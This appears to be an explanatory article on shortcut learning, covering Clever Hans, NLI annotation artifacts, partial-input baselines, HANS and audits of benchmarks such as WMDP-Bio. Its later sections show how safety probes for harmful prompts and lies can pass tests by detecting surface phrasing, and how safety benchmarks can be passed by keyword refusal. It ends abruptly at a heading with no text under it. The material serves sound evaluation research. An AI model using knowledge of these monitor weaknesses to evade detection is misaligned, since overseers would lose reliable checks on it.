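# Checking for shortcuts and dataset artifacts before claiming that a model understands

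## What a shortcut is and why a high test score can hide one

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change in ways that should not matter. A claim that a model understands is about whether it has learned the rule the researcher intended, but a model that relies on a shortcut can score just as well as one that has learned that rule. Researchers also call reliance on shortcuts the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic.

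### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten began teaching a horse named Hans in 1900, using a blackboard and spoken explanations, to prove that a horse educated like a child would think much as people do. When a visitor asked for three times four, Hans tapped the ground twelve times. He was world-famous by 1904. A scientific commission assigned the psychologist Oskar Pfungst to test him, according to Vezzani's *The Elberfeld Horses* (2013).

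*Clever Hans*, Pfungst's 1907 book on the case, describes trials in which the questioner knew the answer and trials in which nobody present did. With number cards, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew what was on the card, and in 8% of 49 trials when he did not. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the two men repeated the test knowing the totals, he got 29 of 31.

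Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders to find out how the horse was getting the answers from the questioner. Hans was right in 89% of trials when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Smaller blinders had given a less clear result, because in over a third of the trials nobody could be sure whether Hans had peered around the edge, and he was usually right in those trials. Von Osten had counted such trials as blind ones, which made it look as if Hans did not need to see anyone.

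The cue was tiny. After asking, the questioner bent forward a little to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right number the questioner's head jerked slightly upward, and Hans stopped. Pfungst found that a questioner could turn his back on the horse and still get the right answer, because the signal was the movement of the head. Retellings often say that Hans read faces, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the machine-learning literature, says so too. Once Pfungst knew the cue, he could control the horse with it. If he asked for 3 plus 4 but did not move until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. Hans was just as accurate when Pfungst never asked the question.

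Nobody had cheated, and the commission concluded in December 1904 that von Osten had trained the horse unintentionally. People were misled because the questioner at an ordinary exhibition knew the answer, so the right number and the head movement occurred together. The movement was a confounder, which is a property that varies together with the one a researcher wants to measure, so that either could explain the result. Harder sums or new questioners would not have separated the two, as long as the questioners knew the answers. Some forty people did get at least a few responses from Hans.

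Even after the Hans case, Karl Krall, a jeweller who inherited Hans, convinced eminent scientists that he had taught other horses to calculate roots. Vezzani notes that Krall turned down all three of Pfungst's requests to study the horses, and that they mostly failed in the few trials Krall ran where the questioner did not know the answer. In 1913 a professional conjurer found that one of the horses stopped tapping when a groom shook his head.

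### Four groups of decision rules

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues describe the same problem in neural networks, starting with a toy example. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures made in the same way. It did no better than guessing once position no longer matched category, because it had learned where stars appear but nothing useful about what they look like.

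An in-distribution test uses examples drawn in the same way as the training examples. In practice, this usually means that someone has randomly split one dataset into a training part and a test part. An out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ systematically from the training examples, as the pictures with the moved shapes did.

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested groups. The widest group contains every possible rule. Within it are the rules that fit the training data, and within those are the rules that also pass an in-distribution test. The innermost group contains only the intended rule, which here is "go by shape". A shortcut is a rule that passes the in-distribution test but is not the intended rule. The toy task has at least two shortcuts, checking the position and counting white pixels. Counting pixels works because the moons were also smaller than the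 stars. The table shows the results of five rules on four sets of pictures.

| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures of the same kind | Positions shuffled | Sizes shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Memorise each training picture | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Go by position | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Count white pixels | passes | passes | passes | fails |
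| Go by shape | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The two columns on the right show that shuffling the positions exposes the position rule but doesn't affect the pixel counter. An out-of-distribution test rules out only the shortcuts that it breaks.

The second column shows why an in-distribution test cannot do even that much. Let ε be the share of in-distribution examples on which a shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. Their accuracies can differ by at most ε, because they give the same answer on every other example. In the star-and-moon data ε is zero, so even a test with a million pictures would give both rules the same score. In real data ε is rarely zero, since some cows do stand on beaches. But if a grass detector and a cow detector disagree on 1% of the pictures, the grass detector scores at most one percentage point lower than the cow detector, which looks like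 ordinary error.

### Where shortcuts come from

A shortcut depends on a correlation in the data. Some correlations also hold in the world, such as the one between cows and grass. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes these from correlations that arise only from sampling, such as when every waterbird photograph in a collection has a photographer's signature and no landbird photograph does. The signature is a dataset artifact, a pattern that comes from how people collected the data and gives away the label. If the pattern comes from the people who wrote or labelled the examples, it is called an annotation artifact.

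Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the hospital alone was enough for a decent guess.

A shortcut also requires training that rewards any cue sufficient to predict the label. A classifier learns from pairs of inputs and labels, which don't show which part of the input should matter. Once a simple predictor works, the usual training objective also does little to make a network learn other features, and Geirhos and colleagues mention networks that came to depend on a single pixel. The cue a network learns depends on its design as well as on the data. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over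 an image, could not have learned the position shortcut in the toy task. A shortcut can also predict the labels in a dataset better than the feature that should matter, if that feature is noisier.

Collecting more examples in the same way does not fix this, because it adds more cows on grass and the correlation remains at any dataset size. Different data can help. Geirhos and colleagues cite work in which researchers altered the training images to block one particular shortcut, and the networks relied on it less. However, someone has to notice the shortcut first. Deleting the obvious cue may not be enough either. Amazon built a hiring tool that favoured men, and removing applicants' names did not fix it, because the names of women's colleges also revealed applicants' gender.

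### Naming the rule before the test

Geirhos and colleagues set three conditions for a good out-of-distribution test. The test data must differ clearly from the training data. The test must have a well-defined intended solution, so asking a network trained on photographs to classify white noise would not qualify. Most current models should also perform poorly on it.

Unlike the other two requirements, the requirement that models struggle is advice about where to spend research time, and it goes out of date as models improve. A test that every model now passes may still be good evidence about those models, as long as the shortcut in question doesn't work on it. A test that is hard for models can also contain shortcuts. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning, was meant to be free of them, but when language models began to do suspiciously well on it, researchers looked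 again and found more shortcuts than expected.

A well-defined intended solution is the harder requirement to meet, because the data do not contain one. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". A network that sorts birds by the water in the background has learned a shortcut if the user wants to sort them by anatomy. If the user wants to sort them by habitat, the same network has learned the right rule, and one that relied on webbed feet would be using a shortcut.

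Researchers who claim that a model understands something therefore have to state the rule they mean before the test. Otherwise they can decide afterwards that whatever the model did was what "recognising birds" meant, and a sceptic can just as easily demand more. Pfungst avoided this problem by planning a test that either side could lose. If Hans answered correctly when no questioner knew the answer, the examination would end there and von Osten would be right about everything.

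Benchmarks make the step easy to skip because they are often named after abilities. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open. "A man is playing the guitar on stage" entails "A man is making music", contradicts "The stage is empty", and leaves open whether the man is famous. The name suggests reasoning about two sentences, but some models did well on NLI datasets by picking out key words that happened to correlate with the labels.

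### How far to prefer the simpler explanation

Often nobody has yet run a test that could show whether a good score comes from the ability being tested or from a shortcut. For such cases, Geirhos and colleagues propose a "Morgan's Canon for machine learning", under which researchers should never credit a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning can adequately explain the result. The original canon comes from Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a British psychologist who warned in 1894 against explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty when a lower one would be enough.

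This is a sound habit of mind, but as a principle it has long caused trouble in animal psychology. Many psychologists took Morgan to mean that the simplest explanation is the likeliest. *Morgan's Canon* (Thomas, 2019) traces this misreading back to 1896. Morgan had written on the page after the canon that simplicity was "no necessary criterion of truth".

Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, points out an ambiguity in the canon that matters just as much for models. When the evidence fits both a higher and a lower explanation, the canon could mean that a researcher should withhold belief in the higher one, or that the researcher should believe the lower one. Fitzpatrick argues against both as general rules, but the second is much worse because it settles a question that the evidence leaves open. Crediting an animal with too little is also an error, and similarly, imagining a shortcut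 that a model could take doesn't show that the model takes it.

A narrower version of Morgan's canon survives these objections. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morgan’s Canon* allows that the canon is useful when researchers already know that the species has the simple capacity, because it is then sensible to rule that capacity out first. Neural networks meet this condition, since their use of shortcuts is well documented. But to explain a particular test result this way, the sceptic should be able to identify a cue in that dataset and show that it could produce that score. Geirhos and colleagues recommend checking this directly by building a baseline that has no access to the intended features and measuring how well it performs.

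Evidence can then overturn the default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes a dispute over whether chimpanzees understand what others see and know or merely follow learned rules about behaviour. Both accounts fit the data, but the sceptical one needed a new rule for each new experiment, which its critics counted against it. Similarly, a model that passes one out-of-distribution test may be using another shortcut that still works on that test. But if it passes a dozen tests that break different cues, the sceptic has to suppose that some other cue happened to work each time, and the intended rule starts to look like the simpler explanation.

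### Why safety claims are exposed

The examples in Geirhos and colleagues date from 2020 or earlier, so they cannot show how readily today's far stronger models take shortcuts. But the argument about in-distribution tests does not depend on how strong the model is, and it also applies to one of the main tools for looking inside current systems.

That tool is the probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's internal activations. These activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes a text, and a researcher trains the probe on them. When a probe predicts well on new examples, a natural conclusion is that the model represents the property and the probe detects it.

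But a probe is a trained classifier too, and if its training and test examples come from a random split of one dataset, it can pass the test by using a shortcut, as the star-and-moon network did. Suppose a team collects lies by instructing a model to deceive and collects honest answers by instructing it to be truthful. The instruction is then a confounder, and a probe that had learned only to tell the two instructions apart would get a perfect score on the held-out half. That score would not show that the probe detects lies, just as the horse's correct answers did not show that it could add.

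A safety benchmark can also contain a shortcut. If all its harmful requests contain alarming words and none of its harmless ones do, a model can pass by refusing any request with alarming words. That model would then help with a harmful request phrased politely without those words.

How strict to be depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes about standards of evidence generally. Wrongly trusting a lie detector is dangerous, so whoever claims that it works should bear the burden of proof. For dangerous abilities, following the canon can lead to the more harmful mistake. If a model does well on a test of hacking skill, accepting the comfortable explanation that it probably found a shortcut, without checking, could leave a real ability unguarded.

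## Baselines that are denied the information the task requires

A partial-input baseline is a model that receives only part of each example, too little to solve the task as intended. The researcher deletes the same part from every training and test example, trains a new model on what remains, and compares its score with that of guessing. If the model beats guessing by a wide margin, something in the remaining part predicts the answers. A high score on the complete examples is then weak evidence that a model used the deleted part.

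### Judging a hypothesis without its premise

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) was the first large English dataset for NLI, with about 570,000 sentence pairs. Crowd workers saw a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. MultiNLI later used the same method with more varied text.

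Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier on the workers' sentences without the premises. It was a bag-of-words model, which uses only the words and adjacent word pairs in a sentence. Its accuracy was 67.0% on SNLI, where always guessing the most common label gets 34.3%, and 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test sets, where guessing that way gets about 35%. Nobody can tell whether a sentence follows from a premise they haven't seen, so the classifier must have relied on patterns in how the workers wrote.

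To find those habits, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The fraction is how often a word and a label occur together, divided by how often they would if they were unrelated. Suppose a word appears in 1% of hypotheses and a third of hypotheses are contradictions. If the two were unrelated, 0.33% of hypotheses would be contradictions containing the word. If the word appears only in contradictions, the actual figure is 1%, so the ratio is 3 and the PMI is log 3. The researchers added 100 to every count so that very rare words would not top the list by chance.

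The top words suggest how the workers wrote their sentences. For true sentences, they often generalised, turning a dog into an "animal" or a guitar into an "instrument". For sentences that might be true, they added plausible details such as "tall" or "sad", or a reason for what someone was doing. Contradictions contained "nobody", "no" and "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity in a photo. "Cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many captions were about dogs. The instructions may be partly responsible for these patterns, since their example turned two running dogs into "animals outdoors".

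No single word identified many contradictions, since each of SNLI's top five contradiction words appeared in at most 3.2% of them. Length was also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis had 9 words, while 60% of entailed ones had 7 or fewer.

### Easy and hard examples

Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into easy examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard examples, which it got wrong. They tested three leading NLI models of the time on both parts, this time with the premises. The best of them, DIIN, got 93.4% on the easy two thirds of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard third. Weighting the two scores by size gives

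0.67 × 93.4 + 0.33 × 72.7 ≈ 62.6 + 24.0 = 86.6,

which matches DIIN's headline score of 86.5% up to rounding. On one of the MultiNLI test sets the gap was wider, with 87.6% on easy examples and 64.1% on hard ones.

The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on annotation artifacts. The gap is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't prove it. A model that copied the hypothesis-only classifier would get every hard example wrong, so DIIN was doing something else on most of them. Hard examples may also be harder for other reasons, since they are likely to include ambiguous and mislabelled pairs.

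Deleting the easy examples can create new artifacts. If a researcher removes the contradictions that contain "no", most of the remaining sentences with "no" are neutral or entailed, so the word now predicts that the label is not contradiction. Models can also learn real inferences from the easy examples, such as that a dog is an animal. Because no individual example is wrong, Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the patterns across the labels instead.

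In one experiment, labels were easier to predict from hypotheses written by language models than from those written by crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the original SNLI instructions. A hypothesis-only classifier scored between 86% and 96% on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on the human-written one. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurred more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's training set. Those are 2023 models, and newer ones may write more varied sentences, but this check is still worth running on any test examples written by a model.

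### Strong baselines and weak ones

A strong baseline shows that a shortcut is available in the data, but not that a model with the full input takes it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the model to a student whose exercises happen to allow cheating. A student who sees only half of each exercise has to cheat, but one who sees everything may still learn the subject.

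They tested this on RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on SNLI. It got 91% with the premise, and a version without the premise got 70%. They took 300 test examples that a simpler model had got right, probably with the help of artifacts, and rewrote the premises by hand so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. The full model got about 73% of these right on average. A model that ignored the premise would have kept giving the old answer and got none right. But the full model's accuracy was only 42% when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailed one.

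A dataset can contain shortcuts even when a partial-input baseline performs poorly on it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this with a modified version of SNLI, in which one code word was added to the premise and another to the hypothesis so that the pair determined the label. Code word A in the premise meant entailment if the hypothesis had B, contradiction if it had F and neutral if it had D. Neither code word reveals the label alone, so a model that relies on the codes can do no better than chance when it sees only one sentence. When it sees both, it can label every example correctly without understanding either sentence.

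SNLI has natural patterns of this kind. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. With that word, the model solved 15% of the supposedly hard examples, those it had gotten wrong from the hypothesis alone. In one of these, the word was "camera" and the hypothesis was that a boy was crying. The model correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because children in the training captions tend to smile at cameras. Gururangan and colleagues had found another pattern that a classifier can't detect without seeing the premise. Among entailed hypotheses, 8.8% consisted entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

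A baseline can also fail because the classifier is too simple to find a cue in the partial input. Its score is therefore a lower bound on what a better classifier could get from the same input.

### Auditing current benchmarks

Many benchmarks for current models have test questions but no training set, which makes it harder to train a baseline. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) get around this by splitting the test questions of visual understanding benchmarks into five parts. They train Qwen2-7B, a text-only model that doesn't receive the images or videos, on four parts and test it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has served as the test set. They also test the model before this training to separate its prior ability from what it gained by training on the other test questions.

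| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about videos) | 24.7% | 42.7% |
| CV-Bench (questions about images) | 47.3% | 60.3% |
| MMMU (questions that need specialist knowledge) | 34.2% | 33.6% |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench contain many questions generated from templates, and the answers follow patterns. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books are the right answer 60 times out of 64.

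Training a baseline without the images did not raise its score on MMMU, which suggests the benchmark has few patterns for such a baseline to learn. But GPT-4o still correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images, which Brown and colleagues attribute mostly to knowledge from its original training. A high score on MMMU is therefore poor evidence that a model can interpret images.

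Models in ordinary use don't train on the test set, but they may train on similar questions. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. They then used hand-written filters to remove the 54% of VSI-Bench questions most exposed to patterns a model can learn without the video. This increased the gap between the trained model's scores with and without video from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. They did not rerun the audit on the remaining questions, and they warn that pruning can create new patterns, as happened with the word "no".

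In some benchmarks, a model must read the log of a failed AI agent and name the step where things went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests rules that ignore the log's content and use only each step's position. On one benchmark, replaying the runs could confirm a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures. In most of the rest, the labelled step was where the agent gave up, so a rule that always names the last step is almost always right. On the failures with a confirmed step, position-only rules did little better than chance.

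### A test of hazardous knowledge

WMDP-Bio is a set of 1,273 multiple-choice biology questions used as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25%. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option gets 46%.

O'Brien and colleagues showed three language models the answer options without the questions. The models chose the correct answer 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1% of the time. All three were right on 405 questions, while independent random guessing would produce about 20 such questions. Removing the 405 left a shortcut-resistant subset of 868. The researchers then tested models they had trained themselves, one on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The table compares the model trained on ordinary text with the more lightly filtered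 of the other models.

| Training text | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Filtered | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The unfiltered model scores 28 points above chance on the full test but only 18 points above chance on the resistant subset, so the shortcut makes the model look more knowledgeable than it is. The shortcut also makes the filter look less effective, since filtering removes about 42% of the above-chance score on the full test but 51% on the resistant subset.

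But biological knowledge must also have helped on the 405 questions, because filtering out biology lowered the score on them by 16.5 points, more than on the others. A model that sees only the options might choose the one that looks different from the rest, or it might work out the question. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, treats only the first strategy as a serious problem, because a model that reconstructs the question still has to answer it. Some of the discarded questions may therefore have measured knowledge fairly well, and the resistant subset may leave out somewhat too many.

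As another check, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, counted only questions that a model got right in all 24 possible orders of the options. The score of Gemma 2B, a small model, fell from 44.0% to 13.5%. This is a good way to remove lucky guesses and a preference for option A, but a model that always chose the longest option would still get 46%, because reordering the options doesn't change which one is longest.

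O'Brien and colleagues also removed the options. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own, adjusted for length, on the 1,076 questions where this made sense. The filtered models then did no better than chance, which suggests that at least some of their remaining score had come from comparing options.

### Probes for harmful prompts

Several research groups have proposed using probes to flag harmful prompts from a model's activations. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained such probes on versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen, using one dataset of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts for each probe. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two datasets.

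They then trained a Naive Bayes classifier on the text of the prompts. It does little more than count how often words and short phrases occur in each class, and it has no access to the language model. It scored between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. The datasets therefore differ so much on the surface that a probe could get a near-perfect score without detecting harm. They ran further tests to see whether the probes were using surface cues.

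| Test prompts | Correct answer | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen harmful datasets (HarmBench, AdvBench) | harmful | 0% to 43% |
| Unseen harmless dataset (Dolly) | harmless | 79% to 95% |
| Harmful prompts with the harm edited out | harmless | 8% to 37% |
| The same edited prompts, reworded | harmless | 83% to 100% |

On the unseen harmful datasets, even the best probe caught fewer than half of the prompts, which is fewer than random guessing would catch. One probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model caught none of the HarmBench prompts.

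To make the edited prompts, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure, so a request about making a bomb became one about making bread, and the correct answer became "harmless". A probe on a smaller Gemma got 24% on the edited AdvBench prompts, wrongly flagging about 76% of them. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless requests in a different style, the probe's accuracy rose to 83%. This is much stronger evidence than the word-count baseline, because the edits separated phrasing from harmfulness and the probe's answers depended on the phrasing. Alarming words also misled the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions with violent-sounding vocabulary, such as ones about killing a computer process.

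When the researchers asked the language models whether prompts were harmful, the models were right on at least 96% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench. The models could recognise harm, but the probes had learned something else. Wang and colleagues see this as a flaw in probing itself, since changing the layer or the type of classifier made little difference. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because every probe learned from two datasets that differed in phrasing as well as in harmfulness. A probe trained on harmful and harmless prompts with matched phrasing might do better.

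### Random labels as a control

A probe can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Their control task assigns every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. ELMo can't have learned these made-up tags, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

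A linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activations, got 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's accuracy on the real tags is slightly higher, but it is weaker evidence about ELMo because the network could learn almost any labelling of the words. Of the two ELMo layers compared, the first gave slightly higher accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

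*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same randomly assigned tag, so the best possible strategy is to memorise each word's tag. Activations that make it easy to identify the word also make these tags easier to learn. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method appeared to be the least selective of those compared, although other evidence suggested it was the most selective. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for caution, but not proof that the model lacks the property.

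High selectivity is easier to misread. It doesn't show that the model represents the property in question, because random labels are unrelated to every confounder as well as to the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, takes it to show that the model does represent the property. If someone assigned random labels to the harmful and harmless prompts, phrasing would no longer predict the labels, and a probe that relied on phrasing would get about 50% on held-out prompts. Its selectivity would be nearly 50 points, even though it had never detected harm.

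A better control keeps the suspected confounder and randomises the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help when inserted into a run where the model answers directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they were detecting more than position.

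The same control would expose the imagined lie detector trained on lies told under one instruction and honest answers given under another. All the labels under each instruction are identical, so shuffling them within an instruction changes nothing and the selectivity is zero. To show that the probe detects more than the instruction, the team would need both lies and honest answers under the same instruction.

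## Test cases where the shortcut and the intended rule disagree

A partial-input baseline can show that a dataset contains a shortcut, but not whether a particular model uses it. A conflict test set is better for checking that, because the suspected shortcut and the intended rule give different answers on its examples. Pfungst ran such a test on Hans when the correct answer to a sum was 7 taps but Pfungst's own head movement indicated 14, and Hans followed the movement.

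When there are two possible answers, a model that follows the intended rule gets nearly every conflict example right, one that follows the shortcut gets nearly every one wrong, and one that guesses gets about half right. A score near zero is therefore stronger evidence of a shortcut than a score of 50%, which may only mean that the model cannot do the task.

### Three shortcuts in language inference

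In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a conflict test for NLI called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). They suspected that models answered "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reused the words of the premise, and described three versions of this shortcut.

| Shortcut | Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
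|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made only of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

All three shortcuts usually give the right answer in the training data. In MNLI's training set, the lexical overlap rule is right for 2,158 pairs and wrong for 261. About half of those 261 have a negation only in the premise, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model could keep the overlap rule and handle these pairs by learning a second shortcut about negation.

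An in-distribution test would hardly have exposed the overlap rule, because the 261 exceptions are less than 0.07% of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs.

For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They filled in each template 1,000 times, which made 30,000 sentence pairs. They chose the vocabulary so that every sentence was plausible, because a model could reject an implausible hypothesis, such as one about a book reading a student, without looking at the premise. They also used only verbs that occurred at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, so that a model couldn't fail merely because it had never seen a verb used that way.

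### Why the two labels need separate scores

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, a leading language model at the time. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, its accuracy differed greatly between pairs where the premise entails the hypothesis and pairs where it doesn't.

| Shortcut | Hypothesis follows | Hypothesis does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
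| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

The average of these six scores is about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A program that always answers "entailment" also gets 50% overall, with 100% on the pairs where the hypothesis follows and 0% on the others. Only the separate scores distinguish it from a coin flip. In a rerun for *UNMASK* (2026), BERT got 52.4% on HANS as a whole but only 9.5% on the lexical overlap pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow.

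BERT got 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". But it got 39% on one group of sentences with "and", so it was not applying the overlap rule to everything. Earlier research had found that BERT does well at tasks that require telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore think BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed, and that the examples in MNLI had not made clear how to use it. The 0% is good evidence about the rule BERT learned for this task, but it doesn't show that BERT was unable to learn a better one.

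Low scores can also mean that a test is unfair or confusing, so McCoy and colleagues gave a sample of HANS to people. Three linguists averaged 97%. The 95 crowd workers who passed control questions averaged 76%, below the 92% that crowd workers scored on MNLI in an earlier study, so HANS is harder for people too. But the 95 workers got 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the others right, so their mistakes did not come from a preference for "entailment". General difficulty therefore can't explain why almost all of BERT's errors were on the non-entailed pairs.

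### Training on the conflict cases

McCoy and colleagues then made another 30,000 pairs from the same templates and added them to MNLI. After retraining, BERT got 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI score did not fall. One of the other models, which has no information about word order, still got only 26% on the lexical overlap pairs whose premise doesn't entail the hypothesis.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because HANS had become an in-distribution test for the retrained BERT. To find out whether BERT had merely memorised the templates, the researchers left some of them out of the training data and tested BERT on those. It got every subject-object swap right without having trained on any. But when the added data contained only passives that don't entail the hypothesis, BERT got 0% on the ones that do, although it had got all of those right before the retraining.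 When the added data contained only passives that do entail it, BERT got 0% on the ones that don't. BERT had apparently learned a new shortcut that tied passive sentences to a single label.

The researchers also tried comparisons from another dataset, where a sentence saying that one animal is not nastier than another doesn't entail the reverse. Retraining raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% on the short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% on the long ones.

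### Old failures and newer models

BERT dates from 2018, and later models do much better. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS without any examples or extra training, above the crowd workers' 76% but below the linguists' 97%. Small models can still score near 50%. Gemma 3 1B got 52.3% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), which could mean either that it was guessing or that it strongly preferred one answer.

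The average can also mislead in the other direction. When Min and colleagues added a formal outline of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's score rose to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MNLI. The outlines exaggerated small differences between sentences, and GPT-4o answered "non-entailment" more often. This raised its HANS score without improving its reasoning, because half the pairs in HANS are designed to catch models that answer "entailment" too readily.

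A related test checks whether models judge a syllogism by its logic or by how believable its conclusion is. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared the answers of 14 models with both the validity and the believability of each conclusion. The strongest models of 2025 largely avoided the shortcut of relying on believability. Six models got more than 95% right on logic, and the answers of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best, agreed with believability about as often as expected by chance. The answers of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, agreed with believability more often than with logic.

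Citing BERT's 0% as a fact about language models in general would therefore be a mistake. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, calls this kind of error underclaiming and gives several examples. In 2017, researchers found that simple automatic changes to reading-comprehension passages cut the best system's score from 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered passages, but papers kept citing the 2017 result as a weakness of current systems. Bowman also randomly sampled ten analysis papers from a 2021 conference and found that none covered a model released after summer 2019 and half covered only BERT.

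Bowman argues that underclaiming causes practical problems. A company that sees its system working has little reason to believe researchers who say the system doesn't understand language, and may then ignore them when they warn about real harms. He proposes that anyone reporting a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current ones, and whether someone designed the test to trick it. A report on HANS would then say that a 2018 model, far weaker than today's, failed a test designed to catch the overlap shortcut.

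Bowman is especially critical of tests made up of examples that a particular model got wrong, since that model scores zero by construction. HANS doesn't have this problem, because McCoy and colleagues wrote its templates from a guess about the shortcut models might use, so BERT could have passed.

Success on HANS may also be weaker evidence for a newer model, because the dataset has been public since 2019 and its sentences may be in the model's training data. BERT's perfect score after retraining shows how much that could help. New sentences with constructions that HANS doesn't cover would be a better test.

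### Probes for evaluation awareness

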